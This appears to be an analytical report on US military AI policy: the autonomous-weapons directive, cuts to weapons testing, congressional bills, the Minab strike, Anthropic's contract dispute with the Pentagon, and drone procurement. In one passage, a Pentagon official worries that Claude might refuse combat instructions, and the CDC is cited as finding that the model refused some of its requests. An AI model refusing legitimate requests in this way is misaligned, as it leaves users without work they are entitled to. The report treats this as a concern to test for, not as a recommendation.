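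The directive also has DOT&E oversee the standards for realistic testing of autonomous weapons and decide what data the services must collect after these weapons enter service. The office can require more tests when engineers change the software.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. The official reasons were that an internal review had found duplicated work and tasks not required by law, and that these slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed warned that the remaining staff might be unable to oversee critical programmes properly.

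The 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The cut probably results from the 2025 reorganisation, since a smaller office without contractors costs less.

Hegseth's $300 million in savings is about half of 1 per cent of the $54.6 billion requested for DAWG, whose purchases the office is supposed to check. Some of the office's work may have been redundant, and the services can keep testing without it. But the department would be buying many more autonomous weapons while cutting the staff whose job is to tell Congress whether those weapons work.

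The Senate committee's defence bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, responsible for training, doctrine and use. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, Senate bill S. 4784 would make the head of such a command the main operational tester for these systems. A specialised command would know more about drones than most testers, but would also have a stake in showing that drones succeed.

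### The Senate committee's framework

The defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would turn much of the directive into law. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could then no longer waive those parts, because it can waive only department policy, not statutes.

The framework sets out more concrete requirements for human judgment. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end an attack and take manual control if something went wrong. The weapon would have to give them enough information to monitor it, and it would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) would have to ensure that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The department would also keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

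The bill would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also restrict tracking people in the United States for activities the Constitution protects. NOTUS points out that the bill still does not explain what level of human judgment is appropriate.

This is a framework for building autonomous weapons, and the committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Republican majority accepted text that closely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Reed and Chris Coons. Senators who supported a military build-up evidently did not think supervision, records and testing would give China the lead.

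The competing bills went further than the committee's text in places. Kirsten Gillibrand's would also have banned AI from choosing nuclear targets, a ban the committee did not accept. Separate proposals by Democratic senators contained more specific protections against domestic surveillance. Elissa Slotkin and Adam Schiff each introduced a bill, and Mark Kelly wrote one with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee used substantial parts of Kelly's bill. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe his provision as a way to keep people in authority over lethal force.

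The House took a lighter approach, with a bill that would give the department a year to update its own policy, including procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and can end each use of force. But the House draft is broader than the directive in one way. A summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* says the new policy would also cover AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about force. It would therefore apply to software that suggests targets to a person.

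The House draft also sets out a programme for reporting AI incidents. Troops, civilian staff and contractors could report problems in good faith, including near misses that could have caused serious harm, without being punished. For the most serious problems, the department would have to confirm that any planned fixes were in place before it continued to use the system. Congress would receive an unclassified annual report with the number of incidents and the main trends.

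### The negotiated text

The negotiated text the Senate Armed Services Committee released on 8 December draws on the committee's own bill and the one the House passed in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also dated 8 December, kept an earlier House plan for a register of test facilities and regional testing centres. It also has sections on DOT&E's deputy directors, the availability of the office's annual reports, and an alternative testing route for selected programmes. Another section would set requirements for the autonomy of unmanned ships.

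These sections cover how the department organises its testing. They do not settle whether the Senate committee's rules on human supervision, records, incidents and nuclear launch will become law. Approval in June does not guarantee that they will, because negotiators can still remove provisions. Zengerle (2026), in *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say*, reported on 9 December that they had removed another set. The House text was a newly introduced bill that still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. Until then, the directive and the earlier reporting laws remain in force.

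### How much time oversight takes

There seem to be no public figures on how many weapons the directive has delayed or stopped, or how long its reviews take. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), the Pentagon said it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Almost three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department was still disclosing little.

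Before the directive was revised in 2023, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review (as reported in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*). In the directive's first ten years, roughly, the review therefore cannot have rejected any weapon or kept one waiting for a decision.

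The directive could still have held back weapons development during that decade. Engineers may have avoided designs that would need the signatures of three senior officials, or made a weapon semi-autonomous to stay within an exception. Those decisions would not appear in any list of refusals. But the technology may also not have been ready, or commanders may not have wanted weapons that chose their own targets. Interviews with programme managers about abandoned designs would help to distinguish between these explanations.

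The department could largely settle whether the directive causes delay by publishing the number of reviews since 2023, how long each took and how many ended in refusal. It could do this without naming any weapons. The yearly reports to Congress may already contain some of this information, in which case legislators can judge the matter better than the public can.

In *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), the Government Accountability Office found that DOT&E's oversight had led to few significant disputes with the services and only limited increases in cost and time. This is better evidence about weapons than the research on environmental rules that Abiri used to argue that regulation need not slow innovation. However, the programmes of that period were mostly conventional weapons that took years to build, and a three-month test matters less for a warship than for a drone that may be obsolete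 in a year.

Testing has also caught expensive failures. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, an automated anti-aircraft gun, after realistic trials showed that it added too little to the Army's existing defences. By then the Army had spent about $1.8 billion, and it might have spent less with better testing earlier on.

Testing does not always have to come before production. In 2007 American troops in Iraq urgently needed armoured trucks that could survive roadside bombs. The Pentagon ordered several designs at once, tested them while factories were building them, and dropped some that did badly. This worked partly because even an imperfect truck was safer than the vehicles troops already had. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies its targets, however, might be worse than no new weapon.

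Some AI oversight requirements take effect too late to delay the adoption of new models. The 2026 NDAA requires the department to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their release. The department could therefore adopt and replace several generations of models before it has to complete the first assessments.

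When the department writes security rules for AI contractors, the same act requires it to weigh the drawbacks of "slowing down" AI against the benefit of reducing security risks. Basumallik and colleagues suspect, based on Hegseth's memo, that the department will favour speed, so they want Congress to check how carefully it weighs the two. A similar comparison for the testing of autonomous weapons would be more useful than a general statement that speed wins.

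### The strike on Minab

In the first days of the war with Iran in 2026, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab. The strike killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). NOTUS reported that the school was listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. Newsweek described press reports in which American officials blamed old intelligence, too much reliance on AI and the failure to heed warnings.

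American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for finding and managing targets, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The system reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

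The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven recommended the school as a target or only displayed an entry that people had made years earlier. Palantir's denial of responsibility could be correct, though the company has an interest in making it. If the record was wrong before it reached Maven, the people responsible for updating it made the original mistake. Even so, software that helps a headquarters strike more targets in a day also lets it act on more old mistakes before anyone notices them.

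A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. The people checking the school could have had longer, because many people work at once and planners prepare lists of fixed targets long before a war. If fifty teams had shared the work, each would have had an average of 72 minutes per target. How much time people spent, and whether they had recent pictures, would be among the most useful facts the investigation could reveal.

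A stricter Directive 3000.09 might not have prevented the strike, because the directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. If Maven recommends a target and a person approves it, the three senior officials may have nothing to review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The House draft would address the same gap by covering AI that influences decisions about force.

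Minab is also a warning against relying on human approval alone. A person who sees a target confidently labelled on a screen, and has no newer picture to compare it with, may approve the strike as quickly as a machine would. A more useful rule would require someone to check how old the intelligence is and whether civilians now use the building. If it covered systems like Maven, the Senate committee's requirement to record the data behind each target would at least help investigators find out what went wrong.

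How much the delay from such a check matters depends on the target. A mobile missile launcher may move within minutes, so an hour's delay could let it fire, but a building will still be there the next day. If a fresh check took an analyst one hour, checking 1,000 buildings would take 125 analysts a full eight-hour shift. That would be a burden at the start of a war, but planners could do much of the work beforehand and save their fastest procedures for targets that move.

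### Weighing failure against delay

A rough calculation shows when a test is worth the wait. Suppose a country faces a 4 per cent chance of war each year and expects to use a new drone for ten years. A three-month test has about a 1 per cent chance of leaving its troops without the drone when a war starts. A fault that nobody discovers in training could hurt them in any war over the ten years, and the chance of a war in that time is about 34 per cent. If a faulty drone would do as much harm as a missing one, the test is worthwhile when it has at least a 3 per cent chance of finding a serious fault.

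If the test takes two years, the chance of fighting without the drone rises to about 8 per cent, and the test is worth the delay only if it has at least a roughly 23 per cent chance of finding a serious fault. These probabilities are invented, but they show why the missing figures on review times matter so much, since a review that rarely finds anything is easy to defend only if it is short.

Once a war has begun, every week of testing is certain to do some harm by keeping a weapon from troops, who will discover many faults themselves. This is the strongest argument for quick approval, and it is why the directive has a waiver for urgent need. The argument assumes that a faulty weapon does no more harm than a missing one. A drone that fails to explode wastes money, but one that attacks friendly soldiers can do much more harm than having no drone. The case for longer testing is therefore stronger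 for weapons that could fail in this way.

### Whether trusted weapons arrive sooner

Supporters of testing argue that it can speed up adoption, because commanders do not use weapons they distrust. In 2007 the US Army sent three small armed robots called SWORDS to Iraq. Although the robots were remotely controlled, not autonomous, troops never fired them in combat, so the Army gained little military benefit from deploying them quickly. Kevin Fahey, an Army official responsible for ground robots, later warned that after a really bad incident it could take 10 or 20 years before anyone tried again.

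Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the revision of Directive 3000.09 because he trusted the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys. He still thought Congress could make a difference by writing into law that people have the central role in decisions about force. His trust is reasonable where officers choose the weapons and bear the consequences, but it is harder to rely on when political leaders tell them to treat slowness as the greater risk.

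The reply also has a weakness, because a rival may accept more failures. Russia has tolerated enormous losses in Ukraine, and an authoritarian government can hide accidents that would lead to hearings in Washington. A country that fields an unreliable weapon early will learn from its mistakes, and may have a better weapon by the time a more careful rival finishes testing.

A rival that tests its weapons less could gain a real advantage in cheap attack drones. If only six in ten work, an army that needs sixty hits can launch a hundred, and it may prefer that to waiting two years for a drone that works nine times in ten. Launching more drones can make up for those that miss or crash, but if the drones sometimes attack friendly troops or civilians, it will also produce more of those attacks. The United States could therefore offset part of the rival's advantage by accepting more misses and crashes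 from expendable drones, while still insisting on thorough tests of how a weapon chooses its targets.

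## When suppliers limit how their AI may be used

Companies can show restraint too, by turning down military work or writing limits into their contracts. Officials then direct the argument against restraint at the company.

Google was the first prominent case. It supplied software that recognised objects in drone footage for Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to the Maven Smart System. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter, and in June 2018 Google told staff it would not renew the contract. Critics connected this decision with the company's recent opening of an AI research centre in Beijing. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. Google replied that it did not work with the Chinese military.

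Whatever Google's Beijing centre contributed, the company's departure from Maven would have helped China only if it had weakened the programme, and there is no public evidence that it did. Palantir took over much of the work, and by 2026 Maven was helping American forces find targets in Iran. Losing Google's engineers may have delayed the programme, but the Pentagon never published an estimate of any delay. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, citing global competition for leadership in AI as one reason.

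### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's demand

Unlike Google, Anthropic wanted to keep its military business. The fullest public account of its dispute with the Pentagon is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it also awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

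That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written with AI-enabled surveillance in mind. An AI company is well placed to judge its own model's reliability but has no special authority on whether surveillance law is adequate.

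On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

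Amodei refused on 26 February. He also wrote, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), that AI was vital for defeating "our autocratic adversaries". Both sides therefore accepted that the United States was in a contest with dangerous rivals.

The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do business with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and two days later the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Amodei argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the formal letter was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement, because it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

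### The court proceedings

Hegseth's department relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. One law, from 2010, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which companies take challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington.

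On 8 April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against interfering in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order a "resounding victory for military readiness", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

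In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). TechNews described this deadline as earlier than the Pentagon's. But 180 days from 5 March also ends on 1 September, so the Pentagon may have extended its deadline by July.

Five days before the laboratory's deadline, Lin ruled that the designation under the 2010 law was illegal. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had no good evidence that the company would sabotage its own model. She noted that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael had emailed Amodei about new contract wording and said "we are very close here". She also ruled against Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's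 ban on contractors' other dealings with the company.

Four weeks later the appeals court ruled the opposite way under the 2018 law, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the department's view that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

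On 20 November, while the petition was still pending, Samuel Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. That court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Unless it reverses this ruling too, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them.

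### What the contract prohibited

At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 19 May, Michael gave senators a much longer list of prohibited uses than the two Anthropic had described. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, said some of them had never been public.

| Subject | Michael's account | Anthropic's account | Lin's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Battlefield management, weapons development, directing interceptions, targeting an enemy's military infrastructure | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic agreed to drop most limits and refused to drop only these two |
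| Shutting Claude off | The company could do it if it disliked a use | It cannot access, change or shut down a deployed model | The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence |
| Approving operations | Officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception | It never tried to limit uses case by case | No evidence of any limit on operations beyond the usage policy |
| Questioning an operation | The company asked about the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, so it was unreliable | It had no objection to the use | An executive made a comment to another supplier; Michael identified no attempt to stop the use |

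The two lists of prohibited uses may both be accurate. Michael was describing the contract still in force, while Anthropic was describing the limits it would have kept in a new one. If so, senators learned from his list what the department could not do under the existing contract, but not what the two sides were fighting about. The lists could also overlap, because a system that directs interceptions without human approval might count as autonomous warfare.

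Michael said confidentiality agreements covered the contract, though he promised Peters he would try to show it to him. Outsiders cannot determine which uses the contract prohibited without its text. Michael wrote in his March memorandum that the existing terms clearly permitted the operation Anthropic had questioned, so those terms cannot have ruled out all use in combat.

The evidence is much clearer on whether Anthropic could shut Claude off, and it suggests that the company could not. A deployed model does not change by itself, Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks it, and the government had retreated from its claim of a "backdoor" by the time Lin ruled. Michael gave a similar account later in the same hearing, when Senator Mark Kelly asked why troops were still using Claude in the war with Iran if it was so dangerous. Michael replied that the department had stopped all updates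 and the cloud provider had blocked access, so nobody could change the model in the middle of a battle.

### Whether a supplier's limits weaken the force

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. When he and Trump announced the ban, both spoke of danger to American troops, and neither mentioned China. Michael made the connection to China at the May hearing, where he contrasted the Communist Party's power to direct Chinese AI companies with the Pentagon's need to "get on a better page" with American ones.

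This argument is sound at its core, because a commander who plans to use AI against incoming missiles needs to know in advance that he may. A weapon with 90 seconds to act would be close to useless if an exception required a phone call to the supplier. Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a vital system. Anthropic could have reduced that uncertainty by agreeing on every exception in writing beforehand.

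Michael also worried that Claude might refuse an instruction in combat. The worry has some basis, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 that Claude refused some of its requests. But the CDC was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. Such refusals come from how Anthropic trained the model, and the Pentagon can test for them before deployment.

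The appeals judges were also worried about unpredictability. At the oral argument, held on the same day as the Senate hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The description is fair, but it applies to every large AI model, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. Unpredictability is therefore a reason to test all the models but offers little reason to exclude one.

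Anthropic could decline to supply a better model on the terms the Pentagon wanted, but it could not switch off the Claude that troops already had. Freezing that software protected the Pentagon from unwanted changes but left it with an ageing model.

Michael did not name an operation that the limits had stopped. He told Kelly that the department's use of AI was still "very nascent" and that the terms would block uses it wanted to expand into. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Lin agreed that the department was free to do so. It is a much weaker reason for Hegseth's further step of telling contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic, because a contractor's use of Claude for payroll does not limit what a missile battery can do.

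### Whether excluding a leading laboratory weakens the force

Elissa Slotkin and Peters also cited the race with China but reached the opposite conclusion. Slotkin said she could not understand "picking a fight" with one of the few leading AI companies, whose products were already in the services' classified systems. Peters said the military needed access to all the most advanced models.

Michael answered that seven of eight companies had signed on the department's terms, naming OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Nvidia and Reflection AI. These companies differ in how well they could replace Claude. Amazon and Microsoft are valuable largely because they run other companies' models, and Nvidia is mainly a chip maker, although it also offers a model. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that when the Pentagon began looking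 for replacements, it tested models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Three strong alternatives are still enough to keep the department from depending on one supplier.

Michael also took the signatures as evidence that his terms were reasonable. Kelly asked how many of the companies had signed after the department dropped Anthropic, and Michael said all of them had, because the department had previously had only one provider. Kelly then asked whether they might have seen what happened to Anthropic and learned what they had to accept. Michael denied it, then conceded that OpenAI might have seen an opportunity. Large companies with their own lawyers probably would not sign terms they considered outrageous, but a company that has just watched a competitor lose its government business has an additional reason to agree.

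The cost of switching is largely unknown. Slotkin asked officials from the Army, Navy and Air Force what it would cost to remove Claude, and none could give a figure. As of September, the department expected to have all its classified work on other models by October, according to Brandi Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). If it met that date, the move took about seven months, which suggests that the substitutes were usable, though not necessarily as good as Claude.

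The best evidence for the senators is that the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly used Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April for defensive cybersecurity work. Lin cited news reports that the NSA had begun using it around that time. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a security risk only weeks earlier. The agency's specialists evidently thought Mythos offered something they could not easily get elsewhere. Their decision is hard to reconcile with a real fear that the company would sabotage its products.

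The NSA's choice of Mythos undermines the case for a blanket ban, but it does not refute Michael's complaint about weapons, because Anthropic's terms had long allowed cyber operations. A department could sensibly use Mythos to find flaws in software and another company's model to guide interceptors.

How far a ban sets the Pentagon back depends on how far the excluded model is ahead of the alternatives. Suppose the best model the Pentagon can still buy is two months behind Mythos, while China's best is six months behind. Giving up Mythos would then cut the department's lead from six months to four. Michael expected such gaps to be brief. He said the rankings changed every few months and that OpenAI might have a better cyber model by June. If he was right, the loss was small, but any lead of a few months was also worth little, including the one he had earlier told Slotkin the country must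 protect.

### Who should set the limits

In his February statement, Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but claimed the right to refuse to supply a product for uses he considered unsafe or undemocratic. A company knows its model's weaknesses better than its customers do, so its warning that the model is unfit for a task is worth hearing even when the company has a commercial motive. However, voters cannot remove a chief executive, and the next one may drop the limits.

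A company's limits are also easier to get around when its competitors do not share them. Palantir took over Google's work, and other companies stepped in when Anthropic refused. A company deciding whether to keep a limit faces a similar problem to a state deciding whether to hold back a weapon. If it expects a competitor to take the contract, its restraint costs it money and may change nothing about how the military uses AI.

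The executive branch has the authority to command and the classified information needed to judge what a war requires. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, though, the law is the only outside limit, and the executive can rewrite its own policies, such as Directive 3000.09, without a vote. If surveillance law has the gaps Amodei described, the clause allows the government to use them.

Slotkin told Michael that a private company should not decide the rules and that Congress should set "left and right limits", as it had for nuclear technology. A law would bind every supplier and every future defence secretary, so no company would lose a contract for insisting on the limits. The Senate's 2027 defence bill includes such limits, covering human control, nuclear launch and surveillance. But legislation is slow and cannot establish whether a particular model is reliable enough for a particular weapon,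 which still requires testing by the department and candour from the supplier.

Joni Ernst, the subcommittee's Republican chair, thought the department should have questioned Anthropic's terms when it first negotiated them. Congress could require the department to report a supplier's limits on use to lawmakers before a new model enters classified systems. Under such a rule, Peters would have known what the contract prohibited without asking Michael at a hearing.

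## How the argument shapes which weapons are bought

A government that accepts the restraint argument still has to choose what to build. It can match a rival's new weapon with a similar one, counter it with a defence, or spend the money where the rival is weak. In the 1970s the Soviet Union had far more tanks in Europe than NATO did. Soviet electronics lagged behind American electronics, so the United States invested in sensors and guided weapons that could destroy the tanks from a distance instead of trying to match their number.

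Describing military competition as a race encourages countries to buy the same weapons as their rivals, since everyone in a race runs the same course. When an official says that China has more drones, the implied remedy is to buy more drones, and legislators can measure progress by counting them. An official who would rather counter drones with jammers or submarines has to explain how such different equipment would stop an invasion. A country may have good reasons to want its own drones, but owning them does not protect it from another country's drones.

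### Meeting a drone swarm

If 100 one-way attack drones approached an American air base in Japan, an American drone swarm could strike the launch sites, or threaten to, but it would not stop the drones already in the air. The base would need jammers, interceptors or directed-energy weapons (lasers or microwaves) to stop those.

In December 2025 the US Army said it would get about 340,000 small drones for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*. A shot from Britain's DragonFire laser costs far less, at under £10 according to the country's defence ministry.

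| Weapon | Approximate unit cost | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Small drone, US Army bulk order | $2,900 | Attacks troops and vehicles at short range |
| LUCAS one-way attack drone | $35,000 | Attacks distant targets, such as launch sites |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,000 to $5,000 | Rams an incoming drone or explodes beside it |
| Coyote interceptor | $100,000 | Shoots down drones a few miles away |
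| Patriot interceptor | $4.3 million | Shoots down missiles and aircraft |
| One laser shot | Under $15 | Burns through one drone at a time |

If each attacking drone costs as much as LUCAS, the swarm costs $3.5 million. Firing one Patriot at each drone would cost $430 million, more than 120 times as much. Firing one Coyote at each would cost $10 million. Using one $5,000 interceptor drone against each would cost $500,000, so the defender could use several per attacker and still spend less than the attacker.

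The price of a laser shot doesn't include the price of the laser itself. If a laser cost $20 million, needed five seconds per drone and had the swarm in range for a minute, it could stop 12 drones. The base would therefore need nine lasers, at a total of $180 million. The same money would buy enough Coyotes for 18 such attacks. Lasers therefore make most sense for bases that expect frequent attacks, although fog or dust can weaken the beam.

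At the May 2026 hearing, Senator Gary Peters said directed energy would probably be the main way to deal with swarms, and that the United States was far behind. Emil Michael replied that the science was largely done and that engineers now had to make the weapons cheaper and smaller. The Department of War acknowledges in its budget book that cost and large-scale production are still problems. *President Trump's FY 2027 Defense Budget Request* (2026), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, urges Congress to speed up cheap interceptors and not to rely too much on immature directed energy. Its argument is stronger for a base that may face drones next year. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants a pilot programme on air defence interceptors, along with faster purchases of low-cost munitions.

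The United States could also invest where China is weak. An invasion of Taiwan would need ships to cross the strait, and submarines can sink those ships however many drones China has. Many of the PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues studied concerned locating American ships and submarines, which suggests that the PLA still finds this difficult. The 2027 US budget request includes 141 heavyweight torpedoes, twice the previous year's order, but the Heritage analysts think the Navy needs more. Race language does little to help the case for buying them, because torpedoes do not sound like part of an AI race.

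The Pentagon also sought more money to defend against drones, not just to match rivals' weapons. For 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones, according to DefenseScoop. For 2027 it requested $54 billion and $20.6 billion respectively, a fourfold increase for autonomous systems and an almost sevenfold increase for defences. The comparison is rough because the department also uses the $20.6 billion figure for a different group of programmes that includes combat aircraft.

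### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary under President Biden, announced Replicator in August 2023. She argued that China's main advantage was numbers and said the United States would "counter the PLA's mass with mass of our own". She promised to field several thousand "attritable" autonomous systems, meaning ones cheap enough to lose, within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest.

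The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Replicator programme seemed to have fielded only hundreds of drones by its deadline, though the exact number is classified. Responsible Statecraft cites the same finding from the Congressional Research Service. T.S. Allen, who directed the programme's first phase until shortly before the deadline, gave a more favourable account in Maher (2025), *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*. He said his team had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands more on contract.

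Both accounts can be accurate, because Maher describes the goal as procuring thousands of drones and most others describe it as fielding them. Replicator may have met the target if orders count, but Hicks had promised to field the drones. Supporters also credit the programme with changing how the Pentagon buys new technology, which is harder to measure.

Some of the drones failed repeatedly in tests, according to DroneXL (2025), a drone news site. Engineers had trouble getting different systems to work together, and UNN's *US military faces difficulties deploying AI-based weapons*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that the military struggled to work out how to use some of the systems in the field. In DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026), a Senate committee staffer said the programme was "buying assets" without a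 coherent way to turn them into units that commanders could use.

The Pentagon created Replicator to counter China, but the program's two-year deadline seems to have had more influence on what it bought. The deadline ruled out anything that was not nearly ready for production. The first product the Pentagon named was the Switchblade 600, an attack drone that the United States was already supplying to Ukraine. It flies about 25 miles, while the Taiwan Strait is about 80 miles wide at its narrowest. Troops on Taiwan could use it against landing craft, but forces on ships or bases farther away could not.

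The military requirement had the least visible influence. The Pentagon never published a calculation of how many drones it would take to stop an invasion, or explained why it chose several thousand. Planners may have made such a calculation in secret, since much of the selection was classified. One reason for the hurry was that, according to American officials, Xi Jinping has told the PLA to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027, though this does not mean he has decided to invade.

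Within about a year, Replicator was moving from matching a rival's forces to countering drones. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. That September the Pentagon chose defence against small drones as the programme's second phase, as Albon (2024) reported in *Small-drone defense is next in Pentagon's Replicator buying push*. In 2025 it moved Replicator to DAWG, which was then part of Special Operations Command.

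### What DAWG would buy

DAWG's proposed budget covers more than drones, although DAWG is known as a drone fund. The Department of War divides the $53.6 billion that depends on reconciliation as follows.

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanned aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles | $16.9 billion | 32% |
| Defences against unmanned systems at more than 250 sites | $14.4 billion | 27% |
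| A supply network that works under attack | $13.5 billion | 25% |
| Technology that lets many systems work together | $4.5 billion | 8% |
| Staff, training and organisation | $4.3 billion | 8% |

Less than a third of the money would buy unmanned systems. The spending on supply and training addresses the weakness the Senate staffer saw in Replicator, and a plan that spent everything on drones would probably be worse.

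The department has said much less about what the $16.9 billion would buy. DroneXL (2026) reports that DAWG handles larger attack drones with enough range for the Pacific, while a separate programme buys small ones. Breaking Defense reports that Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, called DAWG a "pathfinder" that was testing drones and coordination software with companies. Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, told SOFX that he would first look for a better description of how the group would spend the money.

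In October, Pete Hegseth asked for about $50 billion in reconciliation money, though it is unclear whether this is the same money as the $53.6 billion. He expected "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year", and millions in later years. At LUCAS's price, $16.9 billion would buy about 480,000 drones. It could buy millions only if most were small drones with too little range for the Pacific. If the department spent it all on medium-sized drone ships, it might get about 120, since the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists three of them, with some testing, at $427 million. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from the total about the force the department has in mind.

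### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, which a four-star officer would lead. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities". The Army, Navy and other services normally buy equipment and train people, and combatant commands use both in operations. AutoWarCom would combine parts of both roles.

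Hegseth justified the command mainly with the war in Ukraine. He said the war's lesson was "not that one type of drone wins wars" but that armed forces need a system built to help them adapt. This reason for reorganising applies whether or not China is ahead.

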